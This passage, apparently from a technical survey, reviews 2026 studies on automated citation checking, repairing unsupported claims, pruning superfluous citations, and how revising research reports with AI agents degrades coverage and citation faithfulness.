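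In *LLMpedia*, the expert and the model disagreed most about whether evidence refuted a claim or just didn't mention it. Confusing the two has little effect on a score but can mislead an editor, because a refuted claim may need a different number, while an unmentioned one may only need a better source.

A model's price is a poor guide to how accurately it checks citations. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (Leung, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested eight prompted models on 624 pairs of claims and citations with human-reviewed labels. The most expensive model, Claude Opus 4.6, cost 49 times as much as the cheapest, gpt-oss-120b. Opus scored highest at judging whether a source supported a claim, but the differences between models were within the margin of error.

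The main problem was false alarms. The checkers rejected 18% to 47% of the good citations, depending on the model. They also rejected at least 86% of the claims the researchers deliberately altered, including subtle mixtures of truth and error. One altered claim described a Taylor series as a finite sum and cited a textbook that defines it as infinite.

The detection rate may overstate how well checkers detect altered claims. The researchers altered about 60% of the claims, yet only 18% of all the pairs counted as supported, so many unaltered claims must also have lacked support. A checker could have rejected some altered claims because the page was already a poor source for the original claim, without detecting the alteration.

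These false alarms raise the break-even point, the share of unsupported claims in a draft above which a review does more good than harm. With the repair and damage rates assumed in the earlier example, that share is about 11% for a checker that catches 90% of bad citations but rejects 18% of good ones. If the checker rejects 47% of good ones, the share is about 25%.

Checkers can also be too lenient. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (Hwang, Naik and colleagues, 2026) compared Gemini 2.5 Flash's judgments with those of experts on the same claims from research reports. The model and the experts agreed 69% of the time on whether a claim had full support and 75% of the time on whether its citations helped, and the model was usually more lenient. Many of the disagreements were over reports from one system, Elicit. Without those reports, agreement rose to 75% and 81%.

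Some disagreements between a checker and an annotator come from different standards rather than mistakes. In *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026), GPT-5.2 flagged 12 claims that one annotator accepted, apparently because the model was stricter about overstatement. A developer needs to decide how strict the checker should be and test it against people who apply the same standard.

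Small entailment models use little enough compute to run on every claim, but they return only a score. A prompted large model can also describe the conflict between a claim and its source, which an editor needs. A sensible arrangement might use a small model to screen all the claims, then a large model from a different family than the writer to examine the doubtful ones. The mixed pair's results in *MAMM-Refine* give some support for using different families, but none of these studies tests the whole arrangement.

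### Errors that pass every check

A perfect checker would still accept a false claim if the source made the same mistake. For this reason, Gao and colleagues avoid describing RARR as fact-checking. A false source can also introduce an error into a correct draft. If the study behind the two-hour figure in the nose example were wrong, RARR would have replaced a possibly true claim with a false one. Searching for independent sources helps, but several pages may repeat the same original error.

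Checkers can also reject a well-supported claim because its evidence is spread across several passages. For example, a report might say that emissions fell faster in Denmark than in France and cite a page of national figures for each country. Neither page alone supports the comparison. RARR's automatic score uses the best single passage for each sentence, so it would give the comparison a low score. FactCorrector links passages and claims only in pairs, so it might leave the claim unverified and mark it for removal. Judging the passages jointly, as Shi and colleagues did, helps only if the system can identify which ones belong together.

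Checking claims also can't reveal what the draft omits. A claim in the draft can go unchecked too, if the splitter drops it. The human evaluation of *GANDR* couldn't measure how often this happens, because the annotators saw only the claims the tool had extracted.

Finally, a report can mislead even if all its claims are true. If five trials tested a reading programme and only two found a benefit, a report that accurately describes only those two will pass every check but give the wrong impression. *LegalCiteTrust* addresses a related problem by grading whether a citation is applicable, separately from whether the source exists and whether the report represents it faithfully. But this covers only the sources the report cites. To notice the three missing trials, a critic would have to compare the report with everything the search found, and perhaps search again.

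## Repairing unsupported claims and removing superfluous citations

When a checker flags a claim, the reviser can delete it, weaken it, replace its citation or search for more evidence. Suppose a draft says that a four-day week raises productivity by 20%, and cites an article about a trial in which most companies said that their productivity had held steady or improved. The reviser could

- delete the sentence,
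- weaken it to say that most companies in one trial reported steady or higher productivity,
- keep the sentence and cite another collected source that does give the 20% figure, or
- search for studies that measured productivity, and rewrite the sentence to match what they found.

Each of these can raise citation faithfulness, but they affect source recall and coverage differently.

| Repair | Citation faithfulness | Source recall | Coverage |
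|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the claim | Rises | Falls if nothing else cites a relevant source | Falls if the rubric asked for the claim |
| Weaken the claim | Rises if the source supports the new wording | Unchanged | Unchanged or slightly lower |
| Replace the citation | Rises if the new source supports the claim | Can rise or fall | Unchanged |
| Search again | Rises if the search settles the matter | Can rise | Can rise |

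### Matching the repair to the fault

Deleting a claim makes sense if it was invented, but many flagged claims weren't. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* traced the errors in final reports from AI-Q, an open-source agent by Nvidia. About 31% were hallucinations, meaning that the text went beyond the material available to the agent writing it. In the rest, that material supported the sentence, but a citation was missing or incomplete. Deleting those sentences would remove sound content when fixing the citation would be enough.

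The researchers also tried to prevent such errors by adding one sentence to the writer's prompt that prohibited using information without a citation. On 50 questions, citation recall rose from 64.5% to 69.6% and citation precision from 87.6% to 91.0%, while the overall quality score stayed at 52.6. The standard errors were two to four points, so the gains could be partly due to chance, but the change takes almost no effort.

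Weakening suits a claim that overstates real evidence. Such overstatement is still common in recent systems. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) tested seven systems for conclusions stronger or broader than their sources support. For each main conclusion in a report, one agent collected supporting evidence from the cited documents and another looked for evidence that limited or contradicted it. A judge then scored the conclusion from 1 (no overstatement) to 5. The researchers consider a score of 3 or more materially misleading. On questions from ResearcherBench, 27% of conclusions from GPT Sol 5.6 scored 3 or more, compared with 52% from Claude Opus 5.5 and 93% from Gemini Deep Research. These scores may be a little harsh, because an agent told to look for counterevidence will often find some.

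One report in the study concluded that generating images from discrete tokens looked more promising than a design centred on Stable Diffusion. Its sources included the paper on Emu3, a token-based model. Emu3 beat SDXL, a Stable Diffusion model, in a human evaluation, but SDXL scored higher on the automatic benchmark GenEval. The best repair is to report both results. Deleting the conclusion would hide a real result, and a new citation wouldn't change the mixed evidence. Adding "may" to the original sentence would probably satisfy a checker, but the reader still wouldn't learn that the results were mixed.

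A new search is the only repair that can bring in evidence the system doesn't already have. *Why Didn't It Check?* (2026) examined 33 cases in which Qwen3-32B had stated a conclusion while a fact that could overturn it was still unknown. The model withdrew all 33 conclusions when given evidence against them, and none when given supporting evidence or a reply with no information. The evidence in these tests was clear-cut, whereas a web search often finds nothing decisive.

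*SurveyWeave* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for writing academic surveys that can search for more papers during review. One agent manages the papers, another the outline and a third the text. When the writing agent finds that a section lacks evidence, the paper agent can reassign existing papers or collect new ones. Removing all exchanges between the agents lowered the score for evidence reliability from 97.8 to 91.0 out of 100. But this also removed the agents' other reviews of each other's work, so the drop can't be attributed to the loss of searching alone. The full system costs about $28 per survey, while the systems it was compared with averaged between $0.40 and $7.70.

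### Chaganti's repair experiment

Using the same 63 tasks as in the experiment on extract length above, Chaganti also tested three repairs for weak claims: deleting them, rewriting them and giving them new citations. A verifier picked out the claims, and a model from a different family scored the results, so the verifier didn't grade the repairs it had guided. The reports were short, and the four-billion-parameter model that wrote them was given little of each source.

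| Version | Citation faithfulness | Source recall | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft | 0.437 | 0.385 | 0.168 |
| Delete | 0.689 | 0.267 | 0.184 |
| Rewrite | 0.659 | 0.299 | 0.197 |
| Re-cite | 0.672 | 0.275 | 0.185 |

All three repairs made the reports much more faithful and lowered source recall by 22% to 31%. Each task had about 18 gold papers (those the original authors cited), so the averages imply that a typical draft cited about ten sources, seven of them gold. After deletion, it cited about six, nearly five of them gold. Re-citing lowered source recall almost as much as deletion did, presumably because the system often found no collected source that supported the claim.

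Chaganti concludes that no repair beats the draft on the product of the two measures, but all three score higher than the draft, by 0.016 to 0.029. Chaganti tested only the effects of extract length and source quality for significance, not these differences. In the main experiment, showing the model longer extracts of retrieved papers raised the product by 0.043, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.02 to 0.07. If the repairs' results varied as much from task to task as they did in that experiment, the gain from rewriting would be borderline significant and the other two gains could easily be due to chance.

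Another reason for caution is that each product in the repair table equals, to three decimal places, the average faithfulness multiplied by the average source recall. That isn't true of the main experiment, where Chaganti seems to have calculated the product for each task and then averaged. A paired test of the repairs would need the product for each task, so the experiment doesn't establish whether repair improves the product.

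The product is also a debatable summary because it treats a 10% loss of source recall as roughly cancelling a 10% gain in faithfulness, although a missing paper and a false citation do different kinds of harm. A reader who relies on the citations would probably prefer a report in which 69% of cited claims have support to one in which 44% do, even if the first cited two fewer of the papers that another author happened to cite. But the experiment didn't measure coverage, so the repaired reports may have lost content that readers wanted.

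Chaganti argues from this result against repair loops and for longer extracts and better retrieval. But a version given the gold papers and no repairs reached a product of only 0.163, lower than any repaired version. At least with short extracts, repairing a draft raised this measure more than supplying the right sources did. The experiment did not test searching again, the repair most likely to recover the missing papers.

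### Deleting, quoting and rewriting

*Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mulakkayala, van Stein and Plaat, 2026) is a larger comparison that measured how much text each repair method keeps. It started with 916 answers from RAGTruth, a benchmark in which people have marked the unsupported passages. A detector had flagged all 916 answers as containing unsupported content, and a verifier, Qwen-2.5-32B, flagged 3,014 of their 7,926 claims.

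One version of the system deleted every flagged claim. Another tried to replace each claim with the most similar piece of source text, and deleted the claim if the replacement failed a check. The last version tried to rewrite the claim first, tried to replace it if the rewrite failed the check, and deleted it only if both failed. The check rejected any new text that contained a number, date or name missing from the source, or that the verifier did not label as supported.

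| Measure | No repair | Delete | Replace with source text | Rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claims kept | 100% | 62.0% | 71.6% | 79.3% |
| Answers with unsupported content (Qwen-2.5-32B as judge) | 93.6% | 54.4% | 61.9% | 65.2% |
| Answers with unsupported content (Llama-3.1-70B as judge) | 91.4% | 65.3% | 69.1% | 70.5% |

A third judge, Gemma-2-27B, ranked the versions in the same order but found unsupported content in more than 94% of each version's answers.

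Deletion produced the best-supported text but lost the most information. One answer said that a woman was arrested on March 26 and could face 15 years in prison. The source supported the possible prison term but not the arrest date. Deletion removed both claims, while rewriting left "She could face 15 years in prison." Replacement can produce a sentence that is fully supported but answers a different question. In one case, the system replaced a claim about a restaurant's ambiance with a complaint from the source about its menu.

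The scoring somewhat favours deletion, because a judge counts an answer as faulty if it finds even one unsupported passage, and a shorter answer has fewer passages that could be unsupported. The rewriting version also deleted 1,642 of the 3,014 flagged claims, so it was closer to the deletion version than its name suggests.

False alarms were a serious problem. Of the flagged claims that the researchers could match to the human annotations, only 40% overlapped a passage that people had marked as unsupported. The system edited 83.5% of the answers that the annotators considered clean. Those answers kept 75% of their text after deletion and 90% after rewriting. This is an argument for gentler repairs when the checker is unreliable, because a wrongly flagged claim may survive rewriting mostly intact but can't survive deletion. All the models in this study are old, and with a better checker,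 deletion would remove less supported text.

### How citation padding arises

Repairs that add citations can leave a report with more of them than its claims need. Several common design choices encourage this.

The prompt in *VeriCite* (Qian, Fan and colleagues, 2025) requires the model to cite at least one passage in each sentence of its first answer. A sentence that draws a conclusion from the previous three may have no source of its own, so the easiest way for a model to comply with such a rule is to cite a source from a nearby sentence.

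Some metrics reward articles for citing more sources. Hasan, Anik and colleagues (2026) describe in *SourceMinds at CheckThat! 2026* a competition for fact-checking systems that bases a quarter of its score on the share of the supplied sources that an article cites, whether or not those sources support its claims. An article with eight supplied sources could get full marks on that measure by citing all eight after its first sentence.

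Finally, a system may choose citations after the text is complete, which *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation* (2025) calls post-hoc citation. The system then looks for a source that resembles each sentence, but that may not be where the sentence came from. *CiteFix* (2025) replaces each statement's citations with the same number of retrieved documents, choosing those most similar to the statement. A statement that had three citations therefore still has three, even if only one document supports it. Post-hoc citation can still be useful, because a page that supports an uncited sentence gives the reader a way to check it.

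### The leave-one-out test

To find superfluous citations, a system can remove each one in turn and check whether the others still support the sentence. In the notation used earlier, a citation $c$ in the set $C$ is unnecessary for the sentence $s$ if

$$\phi(C \setminus \{c\}, s) = 1.$$

Suppose a report says that new bus lanes cut journey times by 15% and raised passenger numbers by 8%. It cites a traffic survey (A) that gives the first figure, ticket data (B) that give the second, and a press release (C) that gives both.

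| Citation removed | Citations left | Do they support the whole sentence? |
|---|---|---|
| A | B and C | Yes |
| B | A and C | Yes |
| C | A and B | Yes |

Each citation is unnecessary by this test, but removing all three would leave the sentence with no support. The reviser has to remove one and then repeat the test on the rest. If it removes A first, it can then remove B, which leaves only C, the press release. If it removes C first, A and B both become necessary and it stops.

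The test can't show which of these outcomes is better. A careful author would probably keep the survey and the ticket data, which are the original evidence, and perhaps drop the press release. A system that keeps as few citations as possible would keep the press release and drop the other two.

The example also shows how much the definition of citation precision matters. Gao and colleagues' formula gives the press release (C) a score of 1 and the other two citations 0, for an average of one-third. The stricter measure, which requires every citation to be necessary, gives the sentence 0. Under that measure, removing either C or both A and B raises the score to 1, even though the sentence already had full support.

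### Auditing citations in SourceMinds

SourceMinds, Hasan and colleagues' entry in the competition, combines critique, citation repair and pruning. It takes a claim, a verdict and about eight source documents, and writes a fact-checking article. Qwen2.5-32B plans, writes and critiques the article.

1. The system splits the documents into overlapping passages of two sentences and selects ten, with at most two from any source.
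2. A planner lists three to six supporting points, with quotations and links. If the evidence conflicts with the verdict, it has to say so.
3. A writer turns the plan into an article of 250 to 450 words, with a citation in every factual sentence.
4. A gate decides whether the draft needs a critique. It sends the draft on only if there are fewer than three citations, fewer than two different sources, or a substantial factual sentence with no citation.
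5. If the draft fails the gate, the model compares each sentence with the evidence, then rewrites it, changes its citation or removes it. The system discards revisions that are too short or too long, or that have lost all their citations.
6. An auditor removes links to pages outside the supplied documents. For each uncited factual sentence, it takes the three most similar passages and adds a citation if a small entailment model gives one of them a score above 0.5.
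7. The auditor then prunes sentences with several citations. It removes a source if the others still support the sentence and the entailment score changes by no more than 0.05.

The competition's test set had 1,158 claims. Its organizers also supplied a baseline system.

| Measure | SourceMinds | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Citation precision (strict version) | 0.337 | 0.223 |
| Citation recall | 0.339 | 0.240 |
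| Share of supplied sources cited | 0.394 | 0.329 |
| Agreement with a reference article | 0.245 | 0.298 |
| Average | 0.329 | 0.272 |

The citation scores were clearly better than the baseline's, but about two-thirds of the cited sentences still lacked full support. The gate's design helps explain this, because it counts citations without checking whether they support the text. A draft with three irrelevant citations to two sources can skip the critique if every factual sentence has a citation. The writer's prompt already requires a citation in every factual sentence, so a model can pass the gate just by following its instructions.

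The auditor also misses sentences whose only citation is a valid link to a supplied page that doesn't support them. It adds citations only to sentences that have none, and removes a citation only when the remaining sources support the sentence, so it leaves these sentences and their links unchanged.

Pruning can't account for much of the improvement. Under the competition's rules, a sentence can score 1 for precision only if it also scores 1 for recall, so dividing precision by recall gives the share of supported sentences with no unnecessary citations. That share is about 99% for SourceMinds and 93% for the baseline. Pruning may have removed nearly all the unnecessary citations, but there were few to remove, so most of the gap in precision comes from the gap in recall.

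Hasan and colleagues didn't run an ablation, so the gain could come from passage selection, the plan, the critique, the auditor or some combination. They note that the auditor optimizes what the precision metric measures, because both reward citations that are individually necessary. A higher score on that metric is therefore weak evidence that readers would find the citations more useful.

The lower agreement with the reference article could be because, as Hasan and colleagues say, the system cites individual facts well but doesn't reproduce the argument that connects them to the verdict. Length may matter too. The reference articles averaged 2,105 words, about five times the maximum length of a SourceMinds article, and the measure penalizes articles for leaving out content that appears in the reference. The baseline may have written longer articles.

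### Checking statements before the final draft in VeriCite

VeriCite avoids some of these problems by checking statements before it writes the final text. A language model first answers the question from five retrieved passages, and an entailment model deletes any statement that the cited passages don't support. The language model then rates each passage separately and, if the passage is useful, answers the question again from that passage alone. The entailment model checks those statements too. Software labels each surviving statement with the number of its passage. Finally, the language model combines the statements into one answer, removing repetition and merging citations.

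Qian and colleagues tested VeriCite on five open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. The table shows their ablation for Llama3-8B on ASQA, a set of ambiguous factual questions.

| Version | Correct answers found | Citation recall | Citation precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 41.6 | 81.1 | 74.6 |
| No initial answer | 39.2 | 76.1 | 71.2 |
| No answers from single passages | 38.6 | 79.4 | 71.8 |
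| No entailment check | 41.6 | 71.0 | 67.0 |

The entailment check raised citation recall by ten points and didn't change the number of correct answers found. This is better evidence than SourceMinds offers, because only one part of the system changed. But the correctness score measures only whether the expected answers appear somewhere in the text, so it wouldn't show whether the check also removed false statements. The citation measures also use an entailment model, which may favour a system that uses one to filter its statements. In a test on 200 questions, the large model DeepSeek-R1 did about as well as the small entailment model at checking statements, while Llama3-8B did clearly worse when it checked its own.

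Qian and colleagues' claim that VeriCite improves citations while maintaining correctness holds on average over four datasets, but not on ELI5, whose questions ask for explanations and are the closest to a research report. On ELI5, all five models covered 12% to 17% fewer of the expected claims than when they answered in one pass with citations, while the combined citation score rose by 8 to 21 points. As in Chaganti's experiment, better support for the remaining claims came with a loss elsewhere, in this case of content.

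### Deciding which citations to keep

A reviser can avoid some unnecessary citations by first asking whether a sentence needs one. In the evaluation method that Zhang and colleagues built for SurveyWeave, a model makes this judgment for a sample of 120 claims per survey. It labels each place where a citation could go as required, optional, not required or unclear. Figures from other work, comparisons of results and historical claims require a citation. An author doesn't need to cite a source for their own definitions and recommendations, common technical knowledge, or conclusions drawn from facts the survey has already cited.

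The model then decides whether each existing citation contributes to its sentence, and several sources may jointly support a sentence. On 36 topics, Codex, a general-purpose agent running on GPT-6.1 Sol, adequately cited only 64% of the statements that needed a citation, while 97% of its citations were relevant. SurveyWeave scored 97% and 99% on the same two measures. With a strong recent model, missing citations seem to be a bigger problem than irrelevant ones. The reports could still contain superfluous citations, though, because a relevant source that repeats another could count as contributing.

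This part of SurveyWeave only grades finished surveys, but a reviser could use the same labels. It would look for sources for the sentences that require them and leave the rest uncited. However, the model might label a disputed claim as common knowledge, and then nobody would check it.

Some citations are worth keeping even if the sentence is fully supported without them. If two independent trials each found that a drug lowers blood pressure, either one supports the sentence "The drug lowers blood pressure", so the leave-one-out test would remove the other. But readers have more reason to believe the claim when both are cited. Two news stories based on the same press release don't add confidence in this way, and an entailment model can't distinguish the two cases. The writer can make both citations necessary by stating that two independent trials found the effect, since neither trial supports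 that statement alone.

Extra sources also protect the reader against the checker's mistakes. If the checker wrongly accepts one source and removes another that supports the claim, the report gets worse even though its score improves. Such mistakes may be common. *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (2026) reports that a threshold set to catch 90% of easy citation errors caught only 37% of harder ones.

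Authors also cite work for reasons other than support. In a sample of citations by human authors, *Citing Less Critically* (2026) classified 21% as supporting, 19% as contrasting and 60% as simply mentioning other work. In a sentence such as "Unlike earlier trials, this one lasted two years", a citation to an earlier trial can't support the statement about the new one, but it identifies the trials the author means. When language models filled in the citation sentences, they produced fewer contrasting citations than the human authors had. Removing every citation that doesn't directly support its sentence would probably make this worse, because some of those citations point readers to conflicting work.

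## Rewriting a whole report and what it breaks

Revision can make a report worse even when every fault the critic reports is real, because the model may also change text the critic didn't flag. How much the model changes depends partly on how the system produces the new draft.

Suppose a reviewer notices that a report gives the wrong year for a clinical trial. In patching, the model returns the faulty sentence and a replacement, and software swaps them, leaving all other sentences and links unchanged. In regeneration, the model reads the report and the reviewer's comment, then writes the whole text again. Some agents also run new searches first and treat the old report as one more input.

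Rewriting a whole report gives the model many chances to lose a citation or a detail. It has to reproduce each link and attach it to the right claim, often without seeing the page the claim came from. It may merge two sentences that cited different sources, or drop a qualification such as "in adults under 60". A new search may not return the pages that supported the old claims. Even a low error rate adds up. If a model has a 99% chance of copying each of 60 claims correctly, and the errors are independent, the chance that all 60 are still correct is about 55% after one rewrite and 9% after four.

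Patching has weaknesses too. If the wrong year also appears in the summary, patching only the main text leaves the report contradicting itself. A model also can't fix a badly ordered argument one sentence at a time.

### Five agents and three kinds of feedback

Chen and colleagues published their study of revision in January 2026 and updated it in November. They took 266 questions from ResearchRubrics, Dr. Bench and ResearcherBench, and had five agents revise their first drafts in response to three kinds of feedback:

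- Reflection feedback said only "Please reflect on your current report and revise it."
- Content feedback asked for one thing the draft lacked. The researchers picked a rubric criterion that the draft didn't fully meet, and a model turned it into a natural-sounding request.
- Format feedback asked for a change in presentation, such as a glossary or a short summary at the top, which shouldn't affect the content.

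The table shows the percentage-point change in scores after one revision and the break rate (the share of previously covered criteria that got worse). Each number is an average over the three question sets.

| Agent | Feedback | Coverage | Faithfulness | Groundedness | Break rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (o4-mini) | Reflection | −2.1 | −6.6 | −6.0 | 14.9% |
| | Content | −5.9 | −14.5 | −9.6 | 29.7% |
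| | Format | −3.2 | −14.4 | −9.5 | 14.8% |
| Perplexity | Reflection | −5.9 | −61.3 | −53.7 | 20.5% |
| | Content | −10.1 | −19.5 | −15.2 | 34.3% |
| | Format | −14.5 | −33.8 | −29.5 | 27.8% |
| LangChain (GPT-4.1-mini) | Reflection | +3.6 | −5.5 | −5.3 | 8.5% |
| | Content | −8.5 | −6.9 | −11.6 | 38.6% |
| | Format | −6.4 | −3.6 | −8.9 | 23.9% |
| Tongyi | Reflection | −0.3 | – | – | 9.9% |
| | Content | −5.0 | – | – | 31.5% |
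| | Format | −7.4 | – | – | 23.2% |
| DR Tulu | Reflection | −0.5 | −4.1 | −1.2 | 11.4% |
| | Content | +0.3 | −4.8 | −3.7 | 23.5% |
| | Format | −2.1 | −2.3 | +0.8 | 14.0% |

The agents nearly always made the requested change. They fully satisfied the targeted criterion 90% to 94% of the time and made the format change 91% to 99% of the time, except for Perplexity's agent, at 86%. But they also damaged a lot of content outside the feedback. Averaged over the three kinds of feedback, break rates ranged from 16% for DR Tulu to 28% for Perplexity's agent.

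These losses can outweigh the requested improvement. Suppose a draft covers 12 of 20 criteria and the feedback asks for one more. At the average break rate for content feedback, 31%, the revision would lose or weaken coverage of almost four criteria to gain one. Coverage fell by less than this example suggests, because some of the losses were partial and a rewrite may happen to satisfy other criteria.

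Break rates were lower for reflection (13% on average) than for content feedback (31%) or format feedback (21%). Chen and colleagues suggest that agents edit more aggressively when given a specific request. In one example, an agent was asked only to vary the sentence length in an article about the software company Palantir. It dropped a paragraph and no longer mentioned that the company had gone public through a direct listing. It also wrote that Palantir's software links "travel logs", which the original passage did not mention.

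The evidence that revision reduces coverage is stronger for format and content feedback than for reflection. The fall was statistically significant for all five agents after format feedback, for all but DR Tulu after content feedback, and only for OpenAI's and Perplexity's agents after reflection. The researchers also report that break rates were significantly above zero, but this means little because a break rate can't be negative.

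A more useful comparison would be with two first drafts that the same agent writes independently. Those drafts would also cover somewhat different criteria, but the study doesn't report how much they would differ. Errors by the judge probably explain few of the breaks, since two of the researchers reviewed 30 breaks and agreed with at least 95% of the judge's scores.

### How the citations deteriorated

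Perplexity's agent had the largest fall in groundedness because 68% of its reports contained no citations after the request to reflect, compared with 21% after format feedback. If reports without citations scored zero for faithfulness, the reports that kept some must have averaged only about 41%, compared with 74% for the first drafts. An agent that drops every link probably hasn't checked and rejected each one. The product may just handle follow-up messages oddly, in which case we can learn little about self-critique from this result.

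After content feedback, OpenAI's agent still cited sources, but they supported fewer of its claims. The average number of supported claims per report fell from 20.6 to 11.4, while the total number of claims fell only from 64.0 to 55.5.

By contrast, when LangChain's agent was asked to reflect, its reports gained an average of 10.6 claims, but the number of supported claims rose by only 1.7. Groundedness therefore fell, although coverage improved. DR Tulu preserved its citations best. Its reports started with an average of 43.0 supported claims, and none of the three kinds of feedback changed that by more than two.

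A stronger model didn't obviously solve the problem. Chen and colleagues ran OpenAI's agent on ten questions with o3 in place of o4-mini. Reflection broke only 4.6% of the covered criteria, but faithfulness fell by 21.7 points. Content feedback broke 19.1% and lowered coverage by 11.3 points. Ten questions are too few for precise figures, and o3 is old by late-2026 standards.

### More rounds and more requests

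The researchers also ran the agents for up to four turns (a first draft and three revisions) on 75 questions, with one new content request each time. OpenAI's agent, LangChain's agent and DR Tulu gradually improved their coverage, and their average break rate fell from 33% to 21%. Tongyi and Perplexity's agent made little or no progress. By the fourth turn, every agent had lower coverage than it would have reached by making every requested change and breaking nothing. The gap ranged from 9 points for OpenAI's agent to 26 for Perplexity's.

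Some of the lost content had been added in earlier revisions. At the second turn, Perplexity's agent satisfied 90% of the requests made so far. By the fourth, it satisfied only 66% of those made by then, although the earlier feedback was still in the model's input. Citation faithfulness and groundedness also fell over the turns for every agent that cites sources.

As the number of requests in a single message rose, agents still carried out most of them, coverage rose further and break rates fell. This is a good reason for a review stage to collect its comments and send them together, at least when the agent regenerates the whole report each time.

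### An edit plan and a separate reviser

Chen and colleagues tried two remedies on the same 75 questions. In the first, GPT-4.1 turned the feedback into an edit plan for the original agent. Each edit inserted, deleted or modified text at a place marked by a short quotation from the report. In the second, a separate model, Qwen3-30B, revised the report and could run up to ten searches. The table shows the changes from the first draft after content feedback.

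| Agent | Method | Coverage | Faithfulness | Groundedness | Break rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Original feedback | −3.7 | −22.2 | −13.9 | 29.6% |
| | Edit plan | +2.2 | −26.3 | −13.8 | 16.1% |
| | Separate reviser | +5.1 | −30.4 | −9.4 | 10.7% |
| DR Tulu | Original feedback | +0.6 | −4.1 | −4.0 | 25.6% |
| | Edit plan | +3.4 | +1.3 | +0.9 | 14.1% |
| | Separate reviser | +5.8 | −8.4 | −11.3 | 9.5% |

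The edit plan and the separate reviser both protected the content fairly well. The edit plan cut break rates by almost half and the reviser by more than half, and coverage rose in every case. Neither stopped OpenAI's agent from damaging its citations. For DR Tulu, the edit plan kept citation quality about level, while the reviser made it worse. Both remedies helped less when the feedback was about format, where DR Tulu's groundedness fell by 20.1 points with the reviser.

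The reviser received the question, the report and the feedback, but not the pages that the report cited. It could therefore keep the wording of a claim but not check that the link still belonged with it. In the reports from OpenAI's agent, the reviser seems to have increased the share of claims with a citation from about half to nearly two-thirds, while the share of cited claims that were supported fell from 75% to 44%. This would fit a model that adds plausible links without checking them.

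Under the edit plan, the agent still had to write out the complete revised report, so this wasn't true patching either. Its instructions were to change only the places marked by the quotations, and the procedure relied on it to reproduce everything else unchanged.

### Feedback on gaps in the research

A request for one missing fact doesn't explain why the agent missed it. In June 2026, Sabharwal and colleagues tested broader feedback about how the agent had done its research. A judge first graded the report against its DRACO rubric. GPT-4.1 then grouped the met and unmet criteria by topic, looked for patterns and wrote advice on two or three themes, such as using original legislation instead of policy summaries. Its instructions prohibited repeating the criteria.

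They ran three models in LangChain's agent on 50 DRACO tasks. Each model revised its first draft once after being asked only to reflect and, separately, twice with feedback on gaps in its research. Each cell below gives the change in score from the previous draft, then the number of criteria gained and lost, out of 1,998 across all tasks.

| Model | Reflection | Gap feedback, first round | Gap feedback, second round |
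|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | +2.42 (174 / 112) | +15.35 (393 / 126) | +1.34 (237 / 211) |
| GPT-4.1 | +0.09 (158 / 145) | +11.42 (374 / 166) | −4.97 (219 / 281) |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | −0.54 (199 / 198) | +8.15 (301 / 166) | +4.01 (197 / 123) |

Reflection changed the reports a great deal but made almost no difference overall. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's reports met 199 new criteria but no longer met 198 that they had met before. With gap feedback, the models lost about as many criteria as with reflection but gained far more. Rewriting seems to have caused a fairly constant loss of criteria in this agent, and good feedback helped by producing enough new material to outweigh it.

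The small gain for GPT-4.1-mini resembles Chen and colleagues' result for LangChain's agent, which mostly used the same model. When asked to reflect, this agent does a new round of research. That research can add a lot to a weak first draft, even if the model can't identify what was wrong with it.

The gains of 8 to 15 points came from unusually well-informed feedback. The advice was based on the same rubric used to grade the revision, so it covered topics on which the report had lost marks. A deployed system has no rubric for a new question, so its critic has to work out what a good report would contain. Chen and colleagues' content feedback had the same advantage. The results for reflection are closer to what a deployed agent could do alone, and *REFINEBENCH* found a similar gap between unaided revision and revision guided by a checklist.

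The citation score also rose by 5 to 10 points in the first round of gap feedback, but on DRACO this rise is little evidence that the sources support more of the claims.

Two GPT-4.1 reports show how much the result depends on what the new search finds. A report on detecting deepfakes rose from 50 to 79 after the advice recommended specific detection systems and original legal texts. The agent found the relevant article of the EU AI Act and its compliance date, but dropped a statistic on harm to women. A report on the finances of CME Group, an exchange operator, fell from 14.0 to 10.1. The agent found one of the quarterly figures it needed but declared another unavailable, which ruined the calculations that depended on the missing figure. It also replaced a correct net income figure with a wrong one and left out a $500 million debt that the first draft had listed.

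In the second round, weak reports tended to improve and strong ones to get worse. For GPT-4.1, the reports that improved had averaged 44.7 before the round, and those that declined had averaged 66.2. Sabharwal and colleagues explain that a stronger report has less to gain from a rewrite and more to lose. That is probably part of the reason, but noisy scores would produce a similar pattern, because a report that scored unusually high by luck will tend to score lower next time, whatever the agent does.

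### Is the rewriting to blame?

LangChain's agent plans, searches and writes from scratch each time it runs, so its failures may come from this design rather than from a general inability of language models to revise.

There is some evidence for this. In the second round of gap feedback, GPT-4.1 kept 27% of the links and 2% of the five-word sequences from its previous report, and broke 24% of the criteria it had met. DeepSeek-V4-Flash kept 54% of the links and 27% of the five-word sequences, and broke 9% of the criteria. GPT-4.1-mini was in between on all three measures. With only three models, though, other differences between them could explain the pattern. For example, DeepSeek-V4-Flash searched far more, so it may have been better at finding the same facts again.

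Sabharwal and colleagues argue that the problem isn't limited to LangChain, because the agents from OpenAI and Google also lack a built-in way to revise a report. Chen and colleagues' separate reviser had lower break rates, which also suggests that the original agents were part of the problem. But the reviser still broke about a tenth of the criteria, and citations often got worse, so replacing the agent isn't enough.

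Models can also damage a document when they aren't doing any research. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) tested 19 models on pairs of edits in which the second should undo the first, such as splitting an accounting ledger into several files and then merging them back. After 20 edits, the best three models (Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4) had lost or corrupted about 25% of the content on average.

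About 80% of the damage came from a few severe failures, each of which lowered the score by at least ten points in a single pair of edits. Checking a sample of the text after each revision could easily miss one of these failures. The damage was also greater in longer documents. After 20 edits, GPT-5.4 scored 91% on documents of about 1,000 tokens and 60% on those of about 10,000, roughly the length of a long research report.

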